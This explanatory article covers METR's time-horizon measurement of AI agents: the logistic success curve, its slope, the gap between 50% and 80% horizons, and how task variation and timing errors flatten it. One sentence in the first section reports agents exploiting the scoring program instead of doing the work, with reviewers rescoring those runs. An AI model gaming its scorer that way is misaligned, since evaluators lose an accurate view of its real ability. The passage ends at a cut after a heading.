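# The slope of AI agents' success curves and what it says about consistency

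## How an agent's success curve is measured

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own, using software (a scaffold) that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. Agents mostly succeed at tasks that take a person a few seconds and mostly fail at tasks that take a person several days. In 2025 METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a way to measure this pattern. METR plots an agent's probability of success against the time a skilled human needs for the same task, then fits a falling S-shaped curve, called the agent's success curve, to the points. The task length at which the curve falls to 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

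The horizon gets most of the attention, but the curve has a second parameter, the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. An agent with a shallow slope fails some fairly short tasks and still completes some very long ones. Whether a shallow slope means the agent is erratic depends a good deal on the data used to fit the curve.

### Tasks, human times and runs

The original task suite, TH1.0, comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) and combines 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest are the 66 "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplies 97 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to thirty hours. Examples include fixing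 a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation (9 minutes), writing a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a program that tests trading strategies run much faster (8 hours). The other seven tasks, from RE-Bench, are open-ended problems in machine learning research, each counted as eight hours long.

Each task needs a human task time. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and paid bonuses for success and for speed. The human task time is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another four, the task counts as two hours. Kwa and colleagues chose this mean because human times for a task are spread roughly evenly in ratio terms, and because it predicted agents' success better than the ordinary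 average did. Researchers estimated the time for tasks that had no usable timing, including 21 of the HCAST tasks.

Two features of these times matter for anyone reading the curve. First, they leave out failures, and people failed a lot: only 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded. Many of the failures say little about the task, since the payment scheme rewarded people for giving up early and moving on. But dropping them biases the times downwards, most of all on long tasks, where fewer than half of the attempts often succeeded. Second, the people doing the timing were newcomers to each problem. When METR tried a handful of real issues from its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code, and agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times much better. So a "two-hour task" is two hours for a capable person who has just arrived.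 (It is also unrelated to how long the agent takes, which is usually much less.)

Each agent then attempts each task several times. Kwa and colleagues made about eight runs per agent and task, while *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current estimates, gives a figure of six. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring program instead of doing the work, and rescore those runs.

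Every run is scored as a success or a failure. Many tasks are naturally pass/fail. For the others, METR sets a threshold at human level. In HCAST this is the target score the human was aiming for, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw partial scores instead, the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, rose from about one hour to nearly two. They thought this version overstated recent models' abilities, because on most tasks it is easier to average half marks than to match a human half the time.

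### The curve and its two parameters

METR fits each agent separately, with this model:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta(\ln h - \ln t))}$$

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the human task time, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

The formula is easier to read in terms of odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 (four successes for each failure). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number: 0 at 50%, about 1.4 at 80%, about 4.6 at 99%. Probabilities are stuck between 0 and 1, so a straight line through them eventually runs off the top or the bottom. Log-odds have no such limits, and in METR's model they do form a straight line:

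$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta(\ln h - \ln t)$$

Each unit of ln t, meaning each multiplication of the human task time by about 2.7, lowers the log-odds by β. Equivalently, the odds are (h/t) raised to the power β. With β = 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. With β = 0.5, it takes a fourfold increase in length to halve them. (If someone fits the same curve with base-2 logarithms, their slope comes out smaller by a factor of 0.69, so slopes from different analyses need checking before anyone compares them.)

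Changing h shifts the whole curve along the logarithmic axis without changing its shape, while changing β makes it steeper or flatter around the same midpoint. For example, three agents could all have a 50% time horizon of one hour but different values of β. The agent with a β of 1 has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour one. Those chances are 67% and 33% if β is 0.5, and 94% and 6% if β is 2.

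Success is plotted against the logarithm of task length partly because the tasks run from one second to thirty hours, a factor of about 100,000. On an ordinary axis, everything under an hour would be squeezed into a thin strip at the left edge. A straight line in log time also fits the data roughly. Averaging over all their agents, Kwa and colleagues found that it accounts for 83% of the variance in success rates between tasks, with success falling about seven percentage points each time task length doubles.

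That 83% depends heavily on the very short tasks, though. In the discussion under *How to game the METR plot*, an online essay critical of how people use METR's results, one commenter repeated the calculation without the SWAA tasks. The line was about as steep as before, but it explained only 51% of the variance. A reply from METR's side pointed out that narrowing the range of task lengths is bound to lower this figure somewhat. If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variance, however well it tracked difficulty across a wider range. That seems statistically right to me, but human time still leaves much of the variation among tasks longer than a minute unexplained.

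Fitting the curve means choosing the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The fit uses the agent's success rate on each task, taken over all its runs of that task. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that solves one member tends to solve the others. Each task in a family of n therefore gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The code used to contain a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, a mistake METR (2026) corrected in March 2026.

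### One agent from raw results to curve

The table below compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured success rates with those the fitted curve predicts. The measured rates on SWAA and RE-Bench come from Kwa and colleagues, and those for two ranges of task length in between come from *How to game the METR plot*. The model's fitted 50% time horizon was 59 minutes. Kwa and colleagues report that agents' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones. At the 80% point the odds of success are 4, so (h/t)^β must equal 4, which puts the slope β between about 0.8 and 1.0. The last column uses β = 0.9 and takes t as the midpoint of each range on the logarithmic scale.

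| Tasks | Human task time | Observed success | Curve with h = 59 min, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 1–30 seconds | 100% | over 99% |
| Middle range | 1–2 hours | about 60% | about 42% |
| Middle range | 2–4 hours | 0% | about 28% |
| RE-Bench | 8 hours | 4% | about 13% |

The agent succeeded on well over half of its attempts at one-to-two-hour tasks, but its 50% time horizon is just under an hour. Much of this gap comes from its 0% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks. A curve with two parameters can't stay at 60% and then fall abruptly to zero, so the fitted curve is too low before the drop and too high after it. The two-to-four-hour range had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity contests, and *How to game the METR plot* offers the guess that Anthropic had held back on training its model for those. Whether or not that guess is correct, six tasks of a similar kind can clearly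 move the curve.

Assuming a rigid shape for the curve makes METR's estimates more precise, because results on five-minute tasks then help to locate the one-hour point. Another commenter on the essay estimated each horizon using only tasks close to it in length, and got a similar trend across agents with somewhat wider error bars.

An agent can therefore succeed at tasks longer than its time horizon. On the fitted curve, an agent with β = 0.9 still has about a 22% chance of completing a task four times as long as its horizon. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the logistic fit correctly, but it first describes the horizon as the longest task a model can complete, which is misleading.

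### Where the slope sits in a standard test model

METR borrowed its method from item response theory, the statistics that educational testers use to score exams. The standard two-parameter model there looks almost identical:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta_{\text{question}}(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty}))}$$

In this model, the slope is a property of the question. When the slope is steep, people just below the required ability nearly always miss the question and people just above it nearly always get it right. A badly worded question has a shallow slope, since strong students do only a little better on it than weak ones. The testers estimate each question's slope and difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

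METR makes two changes. First, it defines a task's difficulty as the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results, so an agent's ability can be expressed in minutes rather than on an abstract scale. Second, it fits one slope per agent instead of one per task. Kwa and colleagues had many more tasks than agents, so this left far fewer parameters to estimate, and each agent's result no longer depended on which other agents were in the dataset.

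METR's model cannot represent one two-hour task being harder for an agent than another. Both tasks have the same t, so the model predicts the same probability of success for both. Any difference in difficulty can only affect the fitted values of h and β, the model's only free parameters. An exam board that saw a shallow slope would suspect the question, but METR's model assigns β to the agent, which makes it easy to read as a trait of the agent.

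Later analysts have gone back to item response models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* presents a Bayesian version. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) combined an item response model with a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The curve is close to a straight line in log time over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On this curve, moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and METR's formula treats them as equal.

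### The enlarged suite and its thin places

In January 2026, METR released TH1.1, an enlarged suite that added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. It has 228 tasks: 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and 5 from RE-Bench. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated time horizon hardly changed, from 56 minutes in METR's last TH1.0 estimate to 60 on TH1.1, but the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the estimate for a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the changes in tasks and to random variation between runs.

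The suite still has few tasks at some of the lengths that matter for the slope. There are few between the SWAA items, mostly under 15 seconds, and the bulk of HCAST, which starts at around four minutes. TH1.0 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading agents' horizons lay during 2025. METR had human timings for just 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and no task exceeds thirty hours. Once an agent's horizon reaches half a day, there is very little data on how its success rate falls on longer tasks. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks on which the agent did very well. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite.

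Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update to TH1.1 in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

To put a confidence interval around a horizon, METR draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and refits the curve to the resampled data. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on TH1.1, that range is 32 to 106 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, it is 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320. This is wide, though on TH1.0 the upper end was more than four times the estimate. The resampling accounts for chance in the choice of tasks and the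 outcomes of runs, but it treats every human task time as exact.

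## How the slope sets the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

METR reports an 80% time horizon for each agent alongside the 50% one. It fits h and β to all of an agent's runs at once, then finds the task length at which the fitted curve passes 80%. Both horizons come from the same curve, so the gap between them depends only on β.

### The horizon at any success rate

The derivation starts from the odds form of METR's curve:

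$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

To find the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability p, raise both sides to the power 1/β and solve for t. Writing that length as t_p gives

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

which is the formula METR uses for a horizon at any success rate. At p = 50% the bracket equals 1, so the answer is h, as it should be. At p = 80% the bracket is 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Dividing the 50% horizon by the 80% horizon gives the horizon ratio:

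$$\frac{t_{50}}{t_{80}} = 4^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons depends on the slope of the success curve, not on how long the horizons are. An agent with a ten-minute 50% horizon has the same ratio as an agent with a ten-hour one if their slopes are equal.

For a given slope, the gap in hours grows with the 50% horizon. With β = 1 the ratio is 4, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, a gap of an hour and a half. An agent with the same slope and a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours, a gap of 9 hours. The two curves have the same shape on the logarithmic axis, although comparing the gaps in hours might suggest that the second agent's success falls off more gradually.

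The formula also runs backwards. Given both horizons, the slope is

$$\beta = \frac{\ln 4}{\ln(\text{horizon ratio})} \approx \frac{1.386}{\ln(\text{horizon ratio})}$$

so two published numbers are enough to reconstruct an agent's whole fitted curve. All of this holds for the logistic curve only. If agents failed at a constant rate as they worked through a task, for example, the ratio would be about 3.1 for every agent.

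### Odds per doubling

The exponent 1/β makes the ratio hard to picture, so it is easier to count doublings of task length. Each doubling divides the odds of success by 2^β. An agent has even odds at its 50% horizon and needs odds of 4 to 1 to reach 80%. With β = 1, that takes two halvings of the task length, so the 50% horizon is 4 times the 80% horizon. In general, it takes 2/β halvings.

Take an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours. With β = 1, its odds of success are 2 to 1 on a one-hour task (67%) and 4 to 1 on a 30-minute task (80%). With β = 2, it has an 80% chance at one hour and a 94% chance at 30 minutes. With β = 0.77, halving the task length multiplies the odds by only 1.7. The agent then has a 63% chance at one hour and a 74% chance at 30 minutes, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

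The order reverses on long tasks. On a four-hour task, the agent with β = 2 has a 20% chance of success, the one with β = 1 has 33%, and the one with β = 0.77 has 37%. A shallower slope therefore lowers an agent's 80% horizon but raises its chance of success on tasks longer than its 50% horizon.

| β | Doubling task length divides the odds by | Horizon ratio | 80% horizon if the 50% horizon is 2 hours |
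|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 16 | 7.5 min |
| 0.6 | 1.52 | 10.1 | 12 min |
| 0.77 | 1.71 | 6.1 | 20 min |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 4.7 | 26 min |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 30 min |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 2.5 | 48 min |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 60 min |

The ratio between the two horizons is far more sensitive to β when the curve is shallow, because β is in the denominator of an exponent. Lowering β from 1 to 0.9 raises the ratio from 4 to 4.7, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 raises the ratio from 10 to 16. Two shallow curves that look almost identical on a plot can therefore have very different ratios, and a small error in a shallow slope causes a large error in the 80% horizon.

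The slope can also change which of two agents looks better. Suppose one agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, and another has a 50% horizon of 1 hour 48 minutes, which is 4 times its 80% horizon. Both then have an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The first agent has the higher predicted success rate on tasks longer than 27 minutes and the second on shorter tasks, which neither horizon alone would show.

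### Slopes in other units

Slopes fitted to base-2 logarithms, which give the change in log-odds per doubling of task length, need converting before they go into these formulas. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's run data, writes the fit this way, with a negative coefficient γ, and converts it:

$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\ln 2} \approx -\frac{\gamma}{0.693}$$

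Skipping the conversion does real damage. Suppose an analysis gives a slope of −0.6 per doubling. The correct β is 0.87, and the horizon ratio is about 5. A reader who put 0.6 straight into the formula would get a ratio of 10 and think the 80% horizon was half as long as it is. (For a slope per tenfold increase in task length, the divisor is ln 10, about 2.3.)

One way to check the units is to calculate how much the odds of success change when task length doubles. A slope of 0.693 per doubling halves the odds, and so does a β of 1. If two descriptions of the same curve give different changes in the odds, someone has mixed up the units.

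### The 4-to-6 range

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the paper that introduced the method, reports that 50% horizons are four to six times as long as 80% horizons, but its introduction keeps an earlier version's figure of roughly five. Ratios of 4, 5 and 6 correspond to slopes of 1, 0.86 and 0.77. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, this range implies an 80% horizon between 10 and 15 minutes.

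Kwa and colleagues also fitted a growth trend at each threshold. The 50% horizon doubled about every 207 days and the 80% horizon about every 204. This fits the ratio formula. If every agent had the same β, each agent's 80% horizon would be the same fraction of its 50% horizon, and the two trends would be parallel lines on a logarithmic plot. In the paper, β varied somewhat from model to model, but apparently not enough to make the two growth rates differ much.

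METR found that the fitting penalty it corrected in 2026 had generally lowered 80% horizons across all models, with a larger effect on the earlier ones. Without the penalty, the ratios for the models in the 2025 paper would presumably have been a little smaller.

### Ratios for later models

The 4-to-6 range describes the models in the 2025 paper. Some later models fall well outside it.

Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its estimates in December 2025, was the first model at the top of the chart with a clearly wide gap between the two horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 10.7 and a slope (β) of 0.58. The 50% horizon was the highest METR had recorded, but the 80% horizon was about the same as older models'. With a ratio of 5, the same 50% horizon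 would imply an 80% horizon of 58 minutes.

On the fitted curve, Opus 4.5's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from about 72% at one hour to 43% at eight hours. The Decoder's reading is that the model mainly does well on longer tasks. The curve supports this only in a relative sense, because the model still has a better chance on shorter ones.

Claude Opus 4.6, tested on the enlarged TH1.1 suite, has a similar slope. Its 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The 80% figure is derived from a robustness check in which METR adjusted for errors in human task times. The adjusted 80% horizon is 1 hour 16 minutes, which METR describes as 9% above the unadjusted estimate. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the unadjusted 80% horizon is then 10.3, and β is 0.59. This estimate was made after the penalty was corrected, so the penalty can't explain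 why the curve is so shallow.

Other versions of the Opus 4.6 estimate give smaller ratios. On the private tasks alone, the 50% horizon is 7 hours 11 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 51 minutes, a ratio of 8.4. When METR fitted every model with one shared slope, the resulting horizons implied a ratio of about 5.2 and a β of about 0.84, well inside the old range. The shared slope reflects all twenty models in the analysis, from the first GPT-4 to GPT-5.3-Codex, so it describes the typical model better than it describes Opus 4.6.

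Some models fall below the range. Zhao refitted the curves to METR's public data on individual runs, leaving out runs with fatal errors and tasks that a model had attempted only once. On TH1.0, OpenAI's o3 has a β of 1.07 in this refit and GPT-5 has 1.11, which correspond to ratios of 3.7 and 3.5. The old OpenAI model davinci-002 is steeper, with a β of 1.44 and a ratio of 2.6. Of the 32 models that qualified for the TH1.0 analysis, 15 had a β above 1, which means a ratio below 4, compared with only one of 20 on TH1.1.

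These figures don't closely match METR's, which is unsurprising because Zhao's procedure keeps different runs and tasks and never included METR's old penalty. The two suites also cover partly different sets of models, so the drop from 15 of 32 to one of 20 is not a before-and-after comparison of the same agents. Still, a model's ratio clearly depends on the tasks and the fit as well as the model, so using a ratio from one analysis in another requires checking both.

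The table collects these estimates, with dashes where no individual horizons are listed. In the first row, Kwa and colleagues reported the range of ratios, and β follows from it. In the three rows from Zhao, the ratio follows from the fitted slope.

| Model | Suite and source of the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Horizon ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the 2025 paper | TH1.0, Kwa and colleagues | – | – | 4 to 6 | 1.0 to 0.77 |
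| davinci-002 | TH1.0, Zhao | – | – | 2.6 | 1.44 |
| o3 | TH1.0, Zhao | – | – | 3.7 | 1.07 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.0, Zhao | – | – | 3.5 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.0, METR's figures in The Decoder | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1, METR | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 10.3 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | TH1.1, METR | 7 h 11 min | about 51 min | 8.4 | 0.65 |
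| Claude Opus 4.6, one slope for all models | TH1.1, METR | about 8 h 20 min | about 96 min | 5.2 | 0.84 |

### How firm the large ratios are

Uncertainty in either horizon makes their ratio uncertain, and for the strongest models the 50% horizon is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes, the ratio would range from about 4 to 57. These figures are only a rough guide, because every refit changes h and β together, so the 80% horizon would move too. A proper interval would require computing the ratio separately for each resampled curve. Still, the low end suggests that Opus 4.6 might fall within the 2025 range.

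Much of this uncertainty comes from the lack of very long tasks. The logistic curve is symmetric, so the ratio of the 20% horizon (the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to 20%) to the 50% horizon equals the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. The 20% horizon is about 52 hours for Opus 4.5 and more than 120 for Opus 4.6, both far beyond the suite's 30-hour limit. At 30 hours, the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 is still at about 37%, so most of its lower half covers task lengths for which METR has no tasks. As METR acknowledges, the data barely constrain that end of the curve, so the slope depends heavily on results from shorter tasks, including occasional failures on very easy ones.

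For still stronger models, even the 50% horizon, the ratio's numerator, is uncertain. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. When the data support only a lower bound on the 50% horizon, dividing that bound by the 80% horizon gives only a lower bound on the ratio, and therefore an upper bound on β.

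## How differences between tasks of equal length flatten the curve

METR counts each of the five RE-Bench tasks in TH1.1 as eight hours long. In results METR published in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on four of them were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%. The fifth isn't in METR's list of public tasks that the model failed at least once, so its success rate there must have been 100%. The five rates average 40%, close to the 43% at eight hours on the curve METR published for the model in 2025. With so few runs per task, luck explains some of the variation, but probably not all of it.

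Kwa and colleagues also found that, across their whole suite, tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. Different models tend to succeed on the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, so much of the difficulty comes from the task rather than the particular agent. Some of it comes from what they call messiness. They scored the longer tasks on 16 features, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works, and agents did worse on the messier tasks even after allowing for length. Difficulty also varies by subject. In a note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, Thomas Kwa reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks.

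METR's curve has no place for these differences, so they end up in the slope.

### Why averaging makes a curve shallower

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 2 on tasks of equal difficulty. Suppose also that half the tasks of every length are easy for it, as if they were a quarter as long, and the other half are hard, as if they were four times as long. The table gives its chance of success on each kind, the average over both, and its chance if all tasks of a given length were equally hard.

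| Human task time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | All tasks equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 min | 99.6% | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 30 min | 98% | 20% | 59% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% | 2% | 41% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 6% |

On 30-minute tasks, the success rate rises from 80% to only 98% on the easy half, because there is little room above 80%, but falls from 80% to 20% on the hard half. Beyond one hour, the easy tasks raise the average by more than the hard ones lower it. At one hour the two effects cancel, so the 50% horizon stays the same. The 80% horizon falls from 30 minutes to about 12, which raises the horizon ratio from 2 to 4.9 even though the agent's slope is still 2 within each half.

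### How much shallower

Real tasks vary continuously, so a more realistic model gives each task its own deviation e from the average difficulty for its length:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b(\ln h - \ln t - e)$$

Here b is the slope for tasks of equal difficulty. A task with e = 0.69 is as hard for the agent as an average task twice as long, and one with e = −0.69 is as hard as an average task half as long. If e follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, its standard deviation s measures the difficulty spread. Averaging p over all values of e gives a curve that is nearly logistic, with the slope

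$$\beta \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,b^2 s^2}}$$

*Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) gives the general version of this formula and credits it to Diggle and colleagues. The number 0.346 comes from squaring 16√3/(15π), which is about 0.588.

The derivation relies on a convenient resemblance. A logistic curve almost coincides with the cumulative curve of a normal distribution once you multiply the log-odds by 0.588. The cumulative curve gives the chance that a random quantity falls below some threshold. If a second, independent normal quantity adds to the first, the sum is also normal and its variance is the sum of the two variances. So the averaged curve keeps the same shape and only gets wider. Converting back to a logistic curve gives the formula above, which is easier to see through when rearranged:

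$$\frac{1}{\beta^2} \approx \frac{1}{b^2} + 0.346\,s^2$$

Take b = 2 and s = 2. A spread of 2 in natural-log time is a factor of 7.4, so about two thirds of one-hour tasks would lie between the difficulty of an average eight-minute task and that of an average seven-hour task. Then b²s² is 16, and 0.346 times 16 is about 5.5. Adding 1 and taking the square root gives 2.56, so β is 2/2.56, or 0.78. The horizon ratio rises from 2 to about 6, and an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has an 80% horizon of 10 minutes instead of 30. (Averaging the curves numerically instead of using the approximation gives a ratio of 6.3.)

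With the underlying slope b held at 2, the ratio is 2.9 when the spread s is 1 and 12.7 when s is 3. The underlying slope has much less influence once the spread is large. Doubling b to 4 with s at 2 only reduces the ratio from 5.9 to 5.3, and β cannot exceed about 1.7/s, however large b becomes.

We can't determine b and s separately from the observed slope. A β of 0.78 could come from b = 2 with a spread of 2, b = 1 with a spread of about 1.4, or b = 0.78 with no spread. A good logistic fit doesn't let us separate them either, because for one particular distribution of difficulty, the average of many steep logistic curves is exactly a shallower logistic curve. Wang and Louis showed this in 2003, and *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) reviews the result. In their construction, averaging multiplies the slope by a number φ between 0 and 1, which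 is smaller when difficulty varies more. To separate b from s, we need information about individual tasks, especially repeated runs of the same task.

### Errors in human task times

The calculation so far assumes that every recorded human task time is accurate. If some tasks recorded at one hour really take 20 minutes and others take three hours, then tasks with the same recorded time vary even more in difficulty, which makes the averaged curve shallower still.

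Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, estimated the size of these errors in METR's note of March 2026. For tasks that several people had completed, he measured how far their times scattered around the geometric mean. He assumed that each attempt equals the task's true time multiplied by random noise, which is as likely to double the time as to halve it. Under this assumption, 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of the true time. He also compared researchers' estimates with later timed attempts at the same tasks, and found that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true time.

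Timing several people on the same task makes the estimate of its length less noisy. Barry's noise has a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural-log time for one attempt. Averaging the log times of four attempts halves this, so 80% of such averages should fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true value. But according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, including most of the longest ones, have no usable timings.

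The timing errors may also not follow the bell curve that Barry assumed. Tomas Korenblit, a data science undergraduate who modeled the errors using METR's public data, found that they have heavy tails: a few timings are much further off than a bell curve would predict. Barry had checked the bell curve himself and found it passable. In Korenblit's model, assuming larger errors for the estimated times made little difference to the results.

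The averaging formula can be used to estimate roughly how much errors in the recorded times flatten the curve. If the errors are independent of difficulty and of the recorded time, their variance adds to s². With b = 2 and a difficulty spread of s = 1.5, the horizon ratio is 4.1 if the times are exact, 4.7 if each time comes from one attempt, and 5.2 if each comes from a researcher's estimate.

Only errors that differ from task to task flatten the curve. If METR's conventions made every time 25% too short, both horizons would be 25% too short and their ratio would still be correct. Kwa estimates in a note for METR that using the ordinary average of human times instead of the geometric mean produces an increase of about 25%, which mostly moves the curve sideways.

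Noise in task timings can also raise the 50% horizon of a very strong agent, because METR has no tasks beyond thirty hours. Suppose ten tasks all truly take ten hours. With noisy timings, METR will record some at 4 hours and others at 25, and the 25-hour ones will rank among the longest in the suite partly because of the error. An agent that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it completed. At the 80% point, recording a long task as a short one does more harm than the reverse. A four-hour task recorded as 30 minutes adds failures where the agent should mostly succeed, whereas a five-minute task recorded as 30 minutes only adds successes. Barry therefore expects noise to lower 80% horizons in general, and to raise 50% horizons for agents that can solve tasks near the suite's maximum length.

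Barry made a rough check on the second of these effects by capping all task times at eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, while those of older models and the 80% horizons changed less. Some models still had 50% horizons above eight hours, so he concluded that tasks with greatly overestimated times were not producing the long horizons. However, the cap does not correct overestimates below eight hours, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours.

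### Correcting for noise by adding more

Nobody can strip the errors out of METR's human times, but anyone can add more errors and watch what happens. Simulation-extrapolation, or SIMEX, uses this to estimate what the horizons would be with perfect times. Barry applied it as follows:

1. He set the noise already in each time, using a variance of 0.78²/n for a task with n successful attempts and 1.05² for an estimated task. He treated the SWAA times as exact, because they hardly affect the result.
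2. He added further random noise with λ times that variance. At λ = 1, for example, the total noise variance is twice the original. He made 200 noisy datasets for each value of λ and refitted METR's curve to every one.
3. He fitted an exponential curve to the change in the horizon as λ grew, so that the horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(rλ), where r is a fitted constant.
4. He extended this curve backwards to λ = −1, where the total noise variance is zero. The adjusted horizon is the original one multiplied by exp(−r).

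For Claude Opus 4.6, the adjustment lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, which corresponds to the 57% average increase from adding one extra dose of noise. It also raises the 80% horizon by 9%. The horizon ratio therefore falls from 10.3 to 6.0 and β rises from 0.59 to 0.77, which would put the model at the edge of the range for the 2025 paper. On the private tasks alone, the ratio falls from 8.4 to about 5.2. If the adjustment is even roughly right, errors in human times produced a large part of this model's unusually wide gap between the 50% and 80% horizons.

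The adjustment changed other models' 50% horizons less. For models before Opus 4.5, it made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon, though it consistently raised the 80% horizon. Barry roughly estimates that, for the strongest models, the adjustment lowers the 50% horizon by about 30% and raises the 80% horizon by about 20%. He can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60% in the 50% horizon, or an increase anywhere from 0% to 50% in the 80% horizon.

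These ranges are wide partly because all the simulated data lie at λ above zero while the answer lies at −1, so the result depends on the exponential curve holding where nobody can check it. The individual simulations also vary widely. When Barry added about as much noise as the times already contained, 95% of the resulting 50% horizons for Opus 4.6 fell between no change and a 150% increase. The adjusted horizons are single estimates without confidence intervals, and he warns readers not to rely on them too heavily. In a note for METR, Kwa reports that adding independent noise to the human times had minimal impact on the growth trend. He worries more about systematic errors on long tasks, which could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

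Zhao also raises an objection about the kind of error involved. SIMEX as Barry used it assumes that the recorded time equals the true time plus an error unrelated to the true time. Statisticians call this classical error, and timing one person is a natural example. Under classical error, the longest recorded times tend to be longer than the true times.

With Berkson error, by contrast, the true time equals the recorded time plus an error unrelated to the recorded time. For example, a researcher might label a group of tasks "eight hours" when some take five hours and others twelve, but the average is eight. This variation still makes the curve shallower, but long recorded times are not exaggerated on average, so they don't need correcting. METR's fixed eight-hour rating for RE-Bench seems to have roughly this kind of error, and careful researchers' estimates might too.

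SIMEX always adds classical noise. When Barry adds it, the horizons move whatever kind of error was there before, and the method then extrapolates back as if all the original error had been classical. If some of it was Berkson error, the correction goes too far. In an example using Barry's two estimated noise levels, Zhao found overshoots of 5.5% and 9.9%. Those percentages apply to a quantity that Zhao calculates from repeated runs, not to the horizons, so they don't measure any error in the 36% reduction. But a symmetric Berkson error would leave the 50% horizon roughly unchanged, so that reduction looks less secure than the claim that 80% horizons are too low.

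### A typical task or a random one

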